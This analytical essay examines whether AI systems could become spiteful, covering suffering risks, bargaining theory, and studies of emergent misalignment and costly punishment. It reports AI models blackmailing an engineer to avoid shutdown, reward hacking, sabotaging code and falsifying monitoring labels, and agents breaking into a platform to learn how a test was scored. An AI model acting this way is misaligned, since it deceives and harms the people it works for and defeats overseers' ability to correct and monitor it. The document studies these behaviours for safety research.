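Each way that training could make an AI spiteful requires conditions that developers may never create, so a spiteful AI could be quite unlikely. But how much attention it deserves also depends on how bad it would be. Most writers on AI danger treat human extinction as the worst case. A smaller group, many of them at the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies outcomes it considers worse than extinction, and an AI's motive matters much more to them.

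A *suffering risk*, or *s-risk*, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines this as vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor argue that civilizations, like people, can meet fates worse than death. In one survey they cite, a majority of severely ill hospital patients said that being unable to get out of bed would be worse than dying.

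### Types of s-risk

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an *incidental* s-risk, suffering is a by-product of pursuing another goal. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, because the conditions that keep meat cheap also make chickens miserable, though farmers don't set out to do so. A future AI might study human psychology by simulating people in enough detail that they could suffer.

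In an *agential* s-risk, an agent causes the harm on purpose. Baumann's examples include sadism, hatred of an outgroup, vengeance, and wartime threats meant to force the other side to yield. A *natural* s-risk involves no powerful agent. Hunger and disease among wild animals would be an example if such animals lived on a great many planets, but Baumann finds this type the least worrying because nobody has seen any sign of life elsewhere.

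Not all agential s-risks require hostility. An AI might threaten to torture simulated people, then do it because its target refuses its demands. The AI would be causing suffering deliberately, but it may give those people's wishes a weight $\lambda$ of zero. Much of the research on conflict concerns agents like this.

### How a 1% chance can matter as much as the other 99%

Suppose a misaligned AI is about to take over. There is a 99% chance that it is indifferent and kills everyone, and a 1% chance that it is hostile and does something 100 times as bad. Count extinction as one unit of harm. If nothing can be worse than extinction, the hostile AI accounts for only 1% of the total. If the worse outcome counts in full, the expected harm is

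$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1.99$$

and the hostile AI accounts for half of it. Making half of the hostile AIs indifferent would then reduce expected harm by a quarter without preventing a single takeover. Somebody who worked only on preventing takeovers would have to stop a quarter of them to do as much good.

This calculation slightly overstates the case for studying hostility, because an indifferent AI can also cause outcomes worse than extinction. If 2% of the indifferent AIs created suffering minds on a scale also 100 times as bad as extinction, the hostile AI's share would fall from half to about a quarter.

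### From indifferent machines to threats

Early research on s-risks mostly concerned indifferent AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, describes a powerful and "morally indifferent optimization process" that spreads through space. It builds worker robots, factories and supercomputers that simulate the history of the Earth. Even if some of these contained minds that suffer, it would create more of them for the slightest benefit to its goals. Althaus and Gloor compare it to natural selection, which filled the world with suffering animals without any intent. They mention conflict only briefly, noting that a ruthless faction could extort a compassionate one by threatening to bring about something terrible.

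Sotala and Gloor explain why an indifferent AI might build workers that feel pain. Pain evolved as a way to guide behaviour, so it may be the simplest way for the AI to guide its workers. Pleasure might be less useful. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific reactions, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build a creature's skills and social ties. An AI trying to stay in control may have little use for workers that develop these, so it might give them only negative emotions.

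The cruelty in their account comes from people. They imagine developers who tell the first superintelligence to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some owners would almost certainly use theirs to torture others, with the help of an AI that was not itself hostile to the victims.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton's research agenda, appeared in 2019 and 2020 and made conflict, previously a marginal topic, central to research on suffering risks (s-risks). According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the agenda draws on international relations and game theory as well as machine learning. In a March 2021 overview for the Center, Clifton writes that several agential s-risks are among the largest in expectation, and that making AI systems more cooperative is one of the most promising ways to reduce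 them.

The logic of threats explains much of this emphasis. Suppose an indifferent AI wants 20 units of resources from a compassionate one. It threatens to create suffering that the compassionate AI would give up 100 units to prevent, and creating it would use up 5 of the threatener's own units. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat only loses the threatener those 5 units, so the threat isn't believable unless the threatener commits in advance to carrying it out. The target has equally good reason to commit to never giving in. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, the suffering happens even though neither wanted it.

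The threatener in this example wants resources, as Omohundro's chess robot does, and needs no spite. The danger arises because its target cares about suffering. The early conflict agenda therefore relied largely on instrumental reasoning, as the standard account does. It differed mainly in assuming several powerful agents that have to deal with one another, whereas the standard account usually involves one AI that has already overpowered everyone.

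One proposed remedy also depends on the threatener not being spiteful. Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed the idea of a *surrogate goal*, which Clifton illustrates with a harmless button. The target starts to treat a press of the button as it would treat the outcome it really fears. Threateners can then threaten to press the button, and the target gives in or refuses as it would have before. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the button press harms nobody.

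Oesterheld later generalized this into *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before. A threatener that wants only resources loses nothing by accepting the button, but one that enjoys the target's distress would have less reason to accept a harmless substitute.

### Why capable agents might still fight

Fighting is puzzling behaviour for intelligent agents, because it usually destroys something that they could have shared. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, discuss this as the inefficiency puzzle of war. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's.)

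Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units. A fight would destroy 40 units and give each agent an even chance of winning the other 60, so each expects 30 from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30. Clifton's overview lists several reasons why they might fight anyway, two of which come from political scientists' work on war.

One is private information. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B is stronger than it looks and expects 45 from a fight, which would leave A with 15. A can make one final offer. If A offers 46, B will accept whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 54. If A offers 31, a weak B accepts and A keeps 69, but a strong B fights. The lower offer is worth

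$$0.8 \times 69 + 0.2 \times 15 = 58.2$$

to A on average, so A takes the risk. One time in five the result is a fight that both would have avoided by splitting the units 54 to 46. B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would announce the same thing.

The other is the difficulty of making a binding promise. Suppose B is no stronger than it looks, but A is growing fast and is certain to win a fight a year from now. Whatever A promises today, it will be able to demand nearly all of the 100 units next year, because B would get nothing by fighting. B does better by attacking now for an expected 30. A would commit to an even split if it could, since it would do better that way than by fighting today.

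Agents can also misread each other. Clifton mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when a warning system falsely reported an American missile launch. Or agents might commit to incompatible demands, as the threatener and its target did. If A and B each irrevocably demand 60 of the 100 units, they have to fight. All these problems can arise between AI systems that faithfully serve different people. Only the last item on Clifton's list involves an agent's attitude to the other. The agent may not care about finding a mutually beneficial agreement, or may even want to do harm.

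AI systems might be better than people at solving the first two problems. According to *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an AGI could let its opponent inspect copies of it until the opponent was satisfied that it understood the AGI's commitments. Two AGIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal was to follow their treaty. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni still think that AGIs might fight, partly because of strategic pressures early in their development. Inspection would also be of limited help against spite, because A would want to hurt B just as much after B found out about it.

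### What spite does to a bargain

Macé and colleagues argue that spite makes conflict more attractive in two ways. A spiteful agent minds the destruction less, because its opponent loses too, and it enjoys winning more, because its opponent ends up with less. The formula for $U$ shows how large the effect is. In the original example, where each agent expects 30 from a fight, an agent accepts a share $x$ of the 100 units when

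$$x + \lambda(100 - x) \ge 30 + 30\lambda, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x \ge \frac{30 - 70\lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

| Weight $\lambda$ of both agents | Smallest share each accepts | Splits that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| −0.1 | 33.6 | 33.6 to 66.4 |
| −0.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 to 56.7 |
| −1 | 50 | only 50 |
| −1.5 | 54 | none |

At a weight of −1, each agent cares only about how far ahead it is, so the 40 units that a fight would destroy no longer count as a loss. Below −1, the destruction itself becomes attractive and no split can satisfy both agents. Levine's model of human players doesn't allow spite that extreme, so on these numbers spite alone would never rule out peace between two people.

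Milder spite does more damage when it combines with other causes of conflict. Suppose each agent overestimates its own strength and expects a fight to give it 40 and the other 20. Two indifferent agents would still accept any split from 40–60 to 60–40. If each instead puts a weight of −0.5 on the other's payoff, each insists on at least 53.3, so they fight. With this much overconfidence, any weight below −1/3 is enough to cause a fight.

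The result is different if only A is spiteful. An indifferent B accepts anything from 30 up. However much A hates B, A will accept 70 for itself, because fighting would leave B with at least 30 on average. Peace remains possible, but B gets a worse deal the more spiteful A is.

Making AIs less spiteful could have a drawback. If an AI that shares human values seems less spiteful, competitors may offer it less. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because competitors may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already made their own commitments. They also think work on spite matters most when alignment has failed, in which case the AI that loses out doesn't share human values anyway.

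### Cruel people with capable machines

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) study people who enjoy causing harm. They use four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that people with very high levels of these traits often gain power and have played a part in some of history's worst atrocities. After the failed 1944 plot to kill him, for instance, Hitler had the plotters' slow deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

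According to Althaus and Baumann, almost every plausible measure of malevolence correlates with the others, and some psychologists propose a single underlying factor that includes both spitefulness and Machiavellianism, which involves an obsession with power or wealth. The lists of AI goals separate the desire for power from ill will, and in principle the first can exist without the second. But in people, each is some evidence of the other. Experiments could test whether the same is true of an AI that learned from human writing.

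Althaus and Baumann admit that the historical evidence is weak. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extreme ideologies may explain the atrocities better than personality does. They are only somewhat confident that cruel leaders make the long-term future worse.

In this research's most alarming scenario, a sadistic dictator has obedient AI and no remaining rivals, so nobody could stop them from causing suffering indefinitely. Aligning AI with its owner's wishes would not prevent this, because the owner wants the suffering.

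They also consider cruelty in AI itself, though only in a few sentences. They think an AI might develop traits like sadism and psychopathy if these proved useful in training, since both evolved in some humans.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's change of agenda

By March 2021 Clifton was asking how AI systems could come to value harming others, and he called it an important open question how such preferences could lead to vast amounts of suffering. The spite report by Macé and colleagues followed in September 2023 and concentrated on preferences because agents generally try to protect their own. An AI can replace its bargaining method when it finds a better one, but if developers could make its preferences less spiteful early on, those preferences might stay that way even after alignment had failed.

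Conflict was still the main concern in Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, another document from the Center on Long-Term Risk. It describes the threat as the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems. It proposes identifying the properties that make systems more likely to cause such suffering, then looking for them in existing models.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains why the focus then changed. The researchers also considered AIs that want to create suffering outside any conflict, which made spite, sadism and punitiveness more important to them. They moved from measuring such traits to studying how they arise and how to steer them. No single path to catastrophe seemed especially likely, so they wanted research that would be useful in many futures. Personas suited this because researchers can study malicious ones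 in existing language models.

The same agenda argues against treating AI systems as simply aligned or misaligned. It holds that if AIs end up misaligned, indifference to people would be better than malice, whereas the early literature on AI risk treated indifference as the main danger. It bases this preference on how bad malice would be and how easily researchers can study it. These reasons don't include an estimate of how likely malice is, so the change in focus isn't evidence that a hostile AI has become more probable.

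In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports experiments on whether reinforcement learning in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, makes models spiteful in other settings. It had not yet published the results. The center's *Research* page now marks the persona agenda as superseded by a 2026 agenda, *Preventing Malevolent AI*. The new agenda defines malevolent AI as AI that would deliberately create suffering if given the opportunity.

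The other main agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, so the research still covers conflict between agents that needn't be spiteful. A 2026 post on the same page discusses why an agent might refuse such an improvement even though it appears to make everyone better off. For instance, if threats become harmless, the other side may be tempted to demand more.

### Doubts about the priority

The numbers in the 1% example are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If the chance of a hostile AI is 0.01%, its actions would have to be 10,000 times as bad as extinction to account for half the expected harm. Someone can always argue that they would be, by assuming the future could contain enough minds. A method that gives top priority to any scenario that is terrible enough is a poor guide to what people should work on.

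The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that even if each scenario is very unlikely, the chance that at least one happens may not be negligible. If twenty independent scenarios each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 2%. The center also cites factory farming as a precedent.

This is a fair defence of worrying about s-risks in general, but it gives little reason to worry about hostile AI in particular. Many of the scenarios involve indifference or threats, and factory farming is also a case of indifference. History has plenty of precedents for deliberate cruelty, as Baumann notes, but the perpetrators were all human.

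Moral views also affect how much worse an outcome is than extinction. Suppose a future full of happy lives scores 1, an empty one scores 0, and an equally large one full of miserable lives scores $-w$, where $w$ is the weight given to suffering relative to happiness. Extinction is then worse than the happy future by 1, and the miserable future is worse by $1 + w$.

Sotala and Gloor describe classical utilitarians as treating happiness and suffering symmetrically, so $w$ is 1. The miserable future is only twice as bad as extinction, and a 1% chance of a hostile AI contributes about 2% of the expected harm. For that future to be 100 times as bad as extinction, $w$ has to be 99.

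People with other moral views easily reach 100. Some believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others think it is no loss if happy people never come into existence, so they consider extinction much less bad than a utilitarian does, though still terrible for everyone alive at the time. Althaus and Gloor argue that reducing s-risks should appeal to anyone who gives suffering substantial weight, and that people with different values should cooperate.

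Cooperation is harder when reducing suffering risks conflicts with reducing extinction risks. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that measures to reduce one risk may increase another. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one without increasing the other. Making a hostile AI indifferent almost meets that standard. It might make extinction slightly more likely, since a hostile AI could keep its victims alive, but few people would object to it for that reason.

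S-risks may not need separate work. An AI that shares human values wouldn't torture anyone, so preventing misalignment should prevent hostility as well as extinction. Sotala and Gloor agree that general alignment research probably reduces s-risks, and they list it first among their recommendations.

But alignment research doesn't cover every risk. AIs that serve different people could still fight because of private information or broken promises, and an AI that serves a sadist would do what the sadist wants. Sotala and Gloor also worry that an AI that learns human values almost correctly might give too much weight to an old value that people once used to justify suffering. They mention that some Victorians opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams.

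Althaus and Gloor add that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving the best ones, because a good future requires getting nearly everything right. Clifton makes a similar argument about conflict but cautions that if developers have already failed to align an AI, controlling one part of its goals may be harder than aligning it would have been.

Clifton also argues against leaving these problems to smarter future AI systems. Alignment may fail before anyone has a trustworthy system to ask. Even if it succeeds, early systems that serve different people will have to bargain over what to build next, and they may have little time to work out how.

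These replies are stronger for conflict between AIs than for spite. Successful alignment would by itself prevent an AI from being hostile, so separate work on spite is useful mainly if developers fail to make an AI care about people but still keep it from wanting to hurt them. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this combination is possible. They still spent part of their time on spite because current knowledge didn't rule it out and some of the changes to training might take little effort.

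## Do today's models show hostility, or only power-seeking?

Language models have written malicious things about people, blackmailed engineers in tests, and given up points in games to bring a rival down. Hateful text is weak evidence of spite, because a model can produce it while playing a character. Blackmail is also weak evidence, because an indifferent agent might use it to avoid being shut down. Under the costly-harm test, a model shows spite only if it gives something up to harm someone and has nothing else to gain. Researchers have studied this behavior much less than hostile words.

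### Hostile words

In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in their control experiments, neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. The educational control is more revealing because it keeps the flaws and changes only the apparent intention. The model seems to have learned to act like someone who would secretly give a stranger bad code, and to have carried that behavior into other contexts.

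At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with bad advice. For each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, they wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also made it misaligned. A reward carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on a malicious character the model already contains. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the retrained models.

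These results depend on what counts as misaligned. Wang and colleagues count malicious intent to harm or control people, and also the promotion of anything illegal or unethical. They don't count a desire for more power by itself. This is almost the reverse of the lists of AI goals, which stress power-seeking and leave out hostility. But their category is much wider than hostility. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Nothing in this advice suggests that the model wants anybody to suffer. Only three of the 44 test questions are about the model's opinion of humans.

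To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the same team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separated the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, then tested each by *steering*, which means adding the feature to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model writes. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

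Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such features come from. Steering single features in openly available models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched those features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Losing good traits seems to matter as well. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features weaken during the bad training and that restoring them can repair the model. But weakening many of these features in a healthy model does little, so malice doesn't appear to result simply from losing helpfulness.

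Researchers at Anthropic developed a related tool in 2025, the *persona vector*. To compute one, they have a model display a trait and then its opposite, and take the difference in average internal activity. Evil is one of the traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which extracts vectors of this kind, defines an evil persona as one that acts out of hatred and takes satisfaction in human pain. This is sadism in the strict sense, so models evidently have some internal representation of it. A model would need one to write a convincing torturer or to recognize one in a novel, so finding it is little evidence about the model's own goals.

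Training on bad advice is artificial, but *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, happens in ordinary training. It therefore matters whether reward hacking also leads to malice. In the OpenAI experiments, reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making the model broadly misaligned. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a wider effect. Its researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that rewarded cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about malicious goals and sabotage code. The two studies used different models and training, and nobody has established which difference explains the results. A model that only sought reward would also sabotage checks on its own cheating, so that kind of sabotage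 need not be malicious.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to give models a nasty personality, in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The Dark Triad is narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (the Dark Tetrad adds sadism). They trained seven models to give the darkest possible answers to personality questionnaires written for people, sometimes using only 36 items. For comparison, they trained "light" versions to give the opposite answers to the same items. With separate versions for each trait, that made 56 models. They tested the models on questionnaires and dilemmas that were not in the training data.

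In the dilemmas where a harmful act is wrong both by moral rules and by its consequences, untrained models endorsed the harm 22.3% of the time and the combined dark models 44.3%. On another scale, where lower scores mean more enjoyment of other people's pain, untrained models averaged 4.64 out of 5 and the Machiavellian ones 2.39, even though nobody had trained the Machiavellian models on questions from that scale. Traits that go together in people seem to go together in models too, so training a model to have one may also give it others.

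But these are answers to questionnaires from models trained to answer questionnaires, and they may not predict what a model does when its own payoff is at stake. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared 15 standard tests of preferences with behaviour in three games about shared resources. The preferences they inferred from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played. Behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another better than the tests did.

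### Harm for a further end

In June 2025 Anthropic described tests in which a model handled a fictional company's email. The model read in the messages that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0% on the same test (ice-ice-bear blog, 2026).

A model can blackmail someone this way without hostility, because it expects to get something for its silence. A better test for spite would begin after the engineer has refused and the shutdown is certain. Revealing the affair at that point would suggest vengefulness, because an indifferent model would have little reason to do it. The 96% figure is weak evidence of how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers something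 visceral.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for the behaviour. Training might have rewarded it by accident, good training for other tasks might have generalized badly, or safety training might have left a gap. They favour the last explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think the model read the prompt, which described an office full of secrets, as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

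They have three pieces of evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing somebody else. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning, which it shouldn't have done if the rewards were causing it. And the model improved after further training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, though none of the stories involved blackmail. Training on more of these stories, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

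The role of fiction is the least certain part of this explanation. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" picked up its expectations from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company was more definite in public, naming internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen on self-preservation as the primary cause. Training on stories about well-behaved AI might help whatever the cause was, so an improvement wouldn't show that fiction was responsible. A more direct test would be to train a model without stories about evil AI and see whether it still resorts to blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues describe no such test.

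If they are right, though, the blackmail is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it seemed. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it calculates that it can't win games while unplugged. A model that resists because AIs in stories resist has copied the behaviour without the calculation, and it could copy hostility in the same way. Power-seeking is usually said to follow from reasoning, whereas somebody would have to put hatred in. That distinction doesn't hold for a system that may have learned both from fiction.

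More recent incidents mostly have obvious practical motives. Anthropic's case studies from July 2026 describe models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer, and the evaluator METR concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored.

Competition makes this sort of harm easy to produce. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes agents whose reward falls when another agent succeeds. If an agent is losing, can see which rival is in its way and has a tool that would hurt that rival, it will often use the tool without being told to misbehave. None of these conditions produced the behaviour on its own. In one of the settings, 43 of the 44 violations came from an agent that was locked out of a slot it needed at that moment. An agent that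 disliked its rival would presumably have harmed it at other times too.

### Harm at a cost

Economic games come much closer to measuring $\lambda$. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran several of them 100 times with each model. In the ultimatum game, a responder that refuses any share below $x$ of the total is behaving as if

$$\lambda = -\frac{x}{1-x}$$

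because that is the weight at which accepting $x$ is worth exactly nothing to it. In two further games, the model could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate, either with the model itself or with somebody else.

| Model | Smallest share accepted, on average | Implied $\lambda$ | Punished on its own behalf | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | −0.11 | 13% | 98% |
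| o1 | 6.8% | −0.07 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2% | −0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7.6% | −0.08 | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0% | −0.11 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.9% | −0.28 | 79% | 100% |

The implied weights are small. People often turn down $3 out of $10, which implies a weight below −0.43. The models also don't seem to dislike other players in general, since GPT-4o gave away almost exactly half when it was free to keep everything. GPT-4o almost always punished on a stranger's behalf but seldom on its own. A personal grudge should produce the opposite pattern, so this looks more like a rule about fairness.

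In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of punishment on a much larger scale, with about 1,000 people and 4,068 simulated players based on four models. Each player watches somebody divide 30 points with a third person, then can give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out everything the divider kept. The game is anonymous and happens once, so the player gains nothing by punishing.

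All four models punished more often than people did and were less sensitive to how many points they had to give up to do it. People punished more as the division became more unfair, whereas the models left an even split alone and punished sharply as soon as it reached 16 to 14. Giving up 9 points to destroy 16 of the other player's makes sense only if the punisher puts a weight below −9/16, or about −0.56, on the other player's points, which is a lot of ill will towards someone who kept one point more than an even share.

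By the costly-harm test these models are punitive, and deterrence is a hard way to explain the result. But the experiment has weaknesses. The models are old, and each played a character the researchers had described. Asking players to report their feelings before they chose made them punish more. The models had surely read about experiments like this one, so they may have been reproducing the expected result.

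People also show hostility. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) fits a formula much like the one for $U$ to people's choices and finds that a third of the people put a negative weight on the other person's payoff. That is four times the share of spiteful players in the online game that Watson and colleagues ran.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that some models punished generous players, which is harder to see as justice than punishing selfish ones. The players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, which could anonymously spend one token to remove three from another player. Models of three sizes gave the most punishment to those who had contributed most to the group, while the largest model targeted those who had contributed least. Models did not punish more after being punished in the previous round, so this was not revenge. Teo calls the pattern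 unstable, and for models this small, confusion seems a more likely explanation than malice.

The experiment that comes nearest to a direct search for spite is Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*. They had eight models choose how many points they and a rival model would get. One of their payoff tables works well as a measure of $\lambda$:

| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Best choice when $\lambda$ is |
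|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | above −0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | between −0.67 and −0.17 |
| C | 2 | −2 | between −0.75 and −0.67 |
| D | −1 | −6 | below −0.75 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which loses them one point and takes six from the rival. Llama-4-Maverick went further, choosing options that lowered its own score and penalized its rival heavily. With another table, Qwen-3-30B began cooperatively, but after its rival made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the rival's score. This resembles the conditional spite that Levine found in people.

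The instructions described the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model trying to come first had good reason to choose B. In a similar round, Claude defended that choice as taking a modest edge, which it said was reasonable in a competitive evaluation. Much of the evidence also consists of selected transcripts. Running the same game without mentioning evaluation or rank would be far more informative.

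Belonging to a group may bring out hostility that rivalry alone does not. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a scientific conference in which models reviewed one another's papers. Some models belonged to rings of five that had agreed to help each other. Ring members often gave outsiders' papers unfairly low scores, which could have been a way to help the ring. To remove that motive, the researchers told them to consider only how their own papers did. DeepSeek agents in a ring still sabotaged outsiders at 39% of their opportunities, compared with 12% for agents outside the rings. For Qwen agents, the figures were 26% and 15%.

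A simple program that maximized its own acceptances showed no such difference. Li and colleagues attribute the excess to a bias towards one's own group, which language models have shown in other studies. This fits the expectation that a model that learns from people would pick up hostility to outsiders more readily than hatred of everyone. But sabotage still brought a small gain, and the agents may not have fully processed the fact that the ring's success no longer counted.

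Other studies found little sabotage, or behavior that is hard to interpret. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) had five small models earn energy by answering questions and gave them the option of sabotaging each other. Sabotage used 10 units of energy, no more than doing nothing, but only one model ever chose it, four times, always under instructions to maximize its own energy. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models withheld information that others needed, though sharing carried no penalty and their instructions were to help the whole group. Since withholding carried no penalty either, this could be spite, carelessness or a mistaken belief that they were competing.

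A money-burning game would give stronger evidence of whether models are hostile. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) ran one with people, who could spend their own money to reduce the bonus of someone who had relied on a chatbot, with no benefit to anyone. No published version seems to use language models as the players. Anyone who runs one will need to vary the details a good deal, because models can respond to changes that shouldn't matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same number changes how much models cooperate. With very small payoffs, all five models cooperated more when playing a selfish character than when playing a cooperative one.

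### Does a malicious persona have hostile goals?

One reading is that a malicious persona is a performance. A model trained on bad car advice has learned to sound like a villain, and villains say they want people to suffer. The model can write such a sentence without giving anything up. Wang and colleagues also undid the effect of training on insecure code with just 200 harmless examples, which would be surprising if the model had come to deeply want people to suffer.

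The opposite reading is that the role a model plays determines what it does. If "goal" means the description that best predicts behaviour, then a model that reliably plays a vengeful character has vengeful goals while it plays the part. If it has access to email, it can do a victim the same harm as a model that isn't acting. The Anthropic experiments on reward hacking support this reading, because the trained model sabotaged real code as well as talking about bad goals.

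An experiment could resolve part of the disagreement. Researchers could give a model with emergent misalignment a chance to hurt someone when doing so would also leave the model worse off. If it declined, the persona's hostility would be mostly verbal, or at least weaker than its self-interest. Lulla and colleagues did something a little like this. In some of their scenarios, lying earned the model more and left another player worse off. In others, telling the truth helped the other player and left the model only slightly worse off or no worse off at all.

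On average, the combined dark models lied for gain in 1.44 of three scenarios, up from 1.03 for untrained models. They told the helpful truth in 2.31 of three others, only slightly less than the untrained models' 2.41. A spiteful agent should have withheld the truth when it lost nothing by doing so, so these models look selfish rather than spiteful. The narcissistic versions told the helpful truth in only 1.81, which leaves some doubt. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), which strengthened Dark Triad features inside a Llama model, also concludes that different kinds of antisocial behaviour can occur separately. A model that talks like a sadist may therefore lack the most important part of sadism, which is wanting to harm others even when it gains nothing else.

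### Would such traits survive long training?

Today's personas come mainly from text, but future systems will probably have much more reinforcement learning. That training may not remove hostility that never comes up during it. Something similar happened in Anthropic's study of reward hacking, where ordinary safety training on chats made the model behave well in chats, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent.

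Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their stories and documents persisted through reinforcement learning, so good traits can last through at least some of it. This is only indirect evidence about malice, because developers reward good behaviour and try to eliminate cruelty. Anthropic also says it did not test whether the gains from its work with automated alignment researchers survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

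Reasoning models offer a rough hint about the effect of reinforcement learning, since developers generally give them more of it than ordinary models. In Li and Shirado's games, the reasoning models cooperated less in all four model families, but the results for punishment were mixed. OpenAI's o1 punished less than GPT-4o in every game, while DeepSeek-R1 rejected more offers than DeepSeek-V3 and punished slightly more often on behalf of others. The reasoning models also spent longer thinking about each choice, so training may not explain the difference.

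Punitiveness may be the most likely to last through training, because human raters will object to an assistant that enjoys cruelty but may well approve of one that is hard on cheats. The models that paid to punish a 16-to-14 split, for example, were enforcing a fairness norm.

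## What would change if spite were added to the list?

A new row on a list of AI goals is worth having only if it leads somebody to do something differently. A goal probably deserves its own entry if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone can describe how training might produce it.
2. It predicts behaviour that the other entries don't.
3. It calls for countermeasures that the other entries don't.
4. The harm it could do justifies the effort, given how likely it is.

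Most lists already include power-seeking, so it makes a useful comparison.

| Condition | Spite | Power-seeking for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Training that compares agents or copies vengeful people | Almost any long task |
| Distinct prediction | Pays to do harm with nothing else to gain | Keeps gathering power it has no use for |
| Distinct countermeasures | Several | Few |
| Stakes | Possibly worse than extinction | Permanent loss of human control |

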